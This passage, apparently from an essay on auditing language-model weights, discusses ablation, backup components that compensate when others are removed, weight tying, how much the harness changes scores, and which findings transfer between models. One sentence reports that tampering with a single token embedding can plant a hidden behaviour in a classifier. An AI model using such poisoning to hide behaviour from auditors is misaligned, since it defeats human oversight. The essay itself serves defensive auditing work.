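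Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component when each component is measured in the intact model, so an auditor can find the backup only by removing something else first. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, an auditor can find many compensating components without removing anything. The strength of the coupling between two components correlated with how well their weights lined up (0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model), so an auditor with white-box access could use the weights to shortlist candidates.

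One of Gong and colleagues' own results fits the gradual account, since the backups contributed more as the researchers removed one, two and then three main heads. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the same name task, where seven of the ten heads they could reach each followed a straight line with a negative slope. But most of their evidence comes from the true-or-false task, for which they chose components linked to words such as "true" and "false", so dormant backups may still exist elsewhere.

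On either account, the practical remedy is to ask for joint removals. For two components A and B, the auditor can calculate

hidden damage = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

A large positive value suggests that one component can compensate for the loss of the other. This check would be useful for models with extra lookup tables. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept most of its TriviaQA score without its tables, perhaps because its layers hold many of the same facts. The company could remove the tables alone, then some of the feed-forward weights alone, then both together. It should also test unrelated tasks after each removal, because removing both is more likely to damage the model generally.

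### A tied table does two jobs

When a model uses weight tying, an auditor can easily mistake an inability to output a word for a loss of knowledge. Suppose the company sets the shared embedding row for "Seattle" to zero. The model can no longer recognise the word in a prompt, and the word's score as a possible next token is zero in every context. If the model fails to output the Space Needle's location, it may still store the fact but be unable to produce the answer.

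A tied table mostly resembles an output embedding, and this may also affect the early layers. Lopardo and colleagues trained a linear map at each layer to turn the running vector into a next-token prediction, then measured how far that prediction was from the model's final one. At the input, the gap was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 in the untied version. The gap narrowed in later layers. In two other pairs of models, the tied model also had the larger early gap, although the models in one of those pairs differed in size.

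They conclude that the first layers of a tied model contribute less effectively because they receive vectors shaped for output. That is plausible, but the two OLMo runs also used different versions of the training data, and later layers may compensate for the less effective early ones. Making the shared embedding table slightly more like an input embedding did not consistently improve benchmark results. An auditor who finds little in the early layers of a tied model shouldn't assume the same is true of an untied model.

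The length of a token's vector also means something different in tied and untied models. After 10,000 training steps, the untied input vectors were all close to their starting lengths. In the tied table and the untied output table, length rose with how common a token was, then fell for the most common ones. An auditor who searches for unusual tokens by vector length therefore needs to take weight tying into account.

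The company can separate the two jobs without retraining by duplicating the tied matrix and using one copy for input and the other for output. The model's answers stay the same, but the company can now remove a row from one copy at a time. A multiple-choice question also helps, because the model can select the correct answer without writing the word.

Embeddings are worth auditing even when they make up a small share of the weights. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) reports that tampering with a single token's vector can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a text classifier.

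### The ability may depend on software around the model

The same weights can score very differently depending on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and acts on its replies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with a harness that also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

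OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect in GPT-5.6 from retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations. Inspecting the weights alone would not have revealed the 37-point difference in GPT-6 Astra's scores. An ablation run with the standard harness would also have measured a component's importance to a much weaker system than the one customers could use.

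Tools can also make up for knowledge removed from a model's weights. The edited OLMo-2 7B, for example, got worse at recalling facts but could still find them in a text it was given. If such a model could search the web, it might recover most of the lost facts. Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights may therefore make less difference in practice than in a test without tools.

Later training can also mislead an auditor because it changes the weights. Adjusting 18 token vectors was enough to get LLaMA-7B to translate, and trained embeddings can even let layers with random weights perform addition. A good score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do before, and inspecting a model before fine-tuning may reveal little about the fine-tuned version.

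An auditor should ask for the main ablations to be run with the tools, prompts and reasoning settings that users will have, and again with the strongest setup available. The audit report should name the checkpoint and the harness. If customers can fine-tune the model, the auditor should also test a fine-tuned copy.

### Results from one model may not hold in another

Most of the early evidence for the usual advice to look for facts in the feed-forward weights came from GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the causal-tracing experiments on 17 models. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feed-forward outputs did the most to bring back the right answer. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

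Two further tests on Qwen gave conflicting results. In the first, the researchers restored the model's activations but kept the most important attention layers at their noisy values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B this reduced the tracing effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for feed-forward layers. In the second, they blocked the output of five attention layers in a row, and the model produced far fewer words related to the subject. Choe and colleagues prefer the second test because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. But feed-forward layers were very important in the first test, so an auditor looking for facts in a Qwen model should probably ask for both types of layer to be removed.

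The number of components involved also varies widely. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance.

| Model | Choosing the right name | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 heads | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
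| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column uses facts that every tested model in the same family knew. On a larger set that included harder facts, Pythia 6.9B lost 80% of its performance after 4 removals instead of 93. So even for one model and one ability, the answer can depend heavily on the choice of questions.

Venkatesh attributes this to groups of heads in Qwen2.5 sharing their key and value matrices. In the 7B model, 28 heads share four sets, so disrupting one set affects seven heads. However, the two families also differ in their training data and tokenisers, and Venkatesh used different prompts for each. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In models with separate matrices, the most influential head changed the answer in 43–63% of cases, compared with 20% in models that share them.

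A single head in Qwen probably doesn't store the facts either. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer, and it looks more like a general bottleneck, similar to a super weight. In the 0.5B model, the most important head for facts was four layers higher, so even a result from a smaller model in the same family can point an auditor to the wrong layer.

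The 2019 translation result is further still from current models, in which embeddings are usually a much smaller share of the weights.

Some findings do transfer, especially about directions in a model's activations. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, took a direction that separates right from wrong answers in one model and carried it to another. They ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map between their activations. To measure success, they used

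recovery = (accuracy with carried direction − baseline) / (accuracy with the model's own direction − baseline)

where the baseline is the model's ordinary accuracy. Across pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion weights, a map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 77% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only 16% on a set of science questions. When the researchers added prompts that included possible answers, recovery rose to 98% and 88%. A probe for positive and negative film reviews worked as well as the target model's own (89.6% against 89.5%) once the map had seen other reviews. With a map fitted only on school maths problems, it scored 57.5%, not far above guessing.

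This is compatible with *Convergence Without Understanding*, which found that models represent inputs similarly in earlier layers (0.875 on a scale where 1 is identical) but quite differently after they have settled on an answer (0.274). A map can carry one useful direction between two models even if their activations differ in most other ways.

An auditor could therefore develop a probe on an open model and use it on a closed one, if the company shares activations for suitable prompts. The auditor would still need to test the probe on new cases, since lie detectors can fail on unfamiliar lies even in the model they were trained on. Finding a direction that transfers also doesn't show which weights produce it.

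### Can a rough ranking still help?

An auditor with a week has to start somewhere, and an imperfect ranking may be much better than none. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some information about which components matter. Whether it puts them in the right order depends on how much the model compensates for each. If a component has a direct effect D and the rest of the model restores a share r of it, the visible damage is

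visible damage = (1 − r) × D

A component with direct effect D = 10 and r = 0.7 causes damage of 3. A component with half the direct effect but r = 0.2 causes damage of 4, so it ranks higher. Ranking components by damage is reliable only if r is similar across them or their direct effects are very different. Rushing and Nanda found large differences in r between heads. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise from individual tokens but doesn't remove these differences.

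Gong and colleagues ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the damage from removing each one alone. A backup head ranked above an ordinary head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking by growth after removing the main heads raised this to 94%. The improvement depended on removing the right heads first, because removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave results no better than chance. In a wider test on several mechanisms, growth agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Joint removal is therefore promising for finding backups but not yet dependable.

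A component ranking from another model can provide a first guess. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses importance scores from one model to predict which components matter in another, and cites evidence that similar algorithms recur across model sizes even when different components carry them out. The auditor should still check the top candidates in the audited model.

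I would trust a ranking enough to plan an inspection if it came from the right checkpoint, used questions close to the auditor's concern, and stayed roughly the same under two methods of removing components. Removing the top-ranked components should also do more harm than removing random sets of the same size. Such a ranking helps an auditor decide where to look first, but it may not show where an edit would work. Low-ranked components still need inspection, because some may matter only when others are removed. In intact GPT-2 small, for example, the eight backup heads seemed little more important than the rest, yet they kept the model choosing the right name after the main heads were removed.
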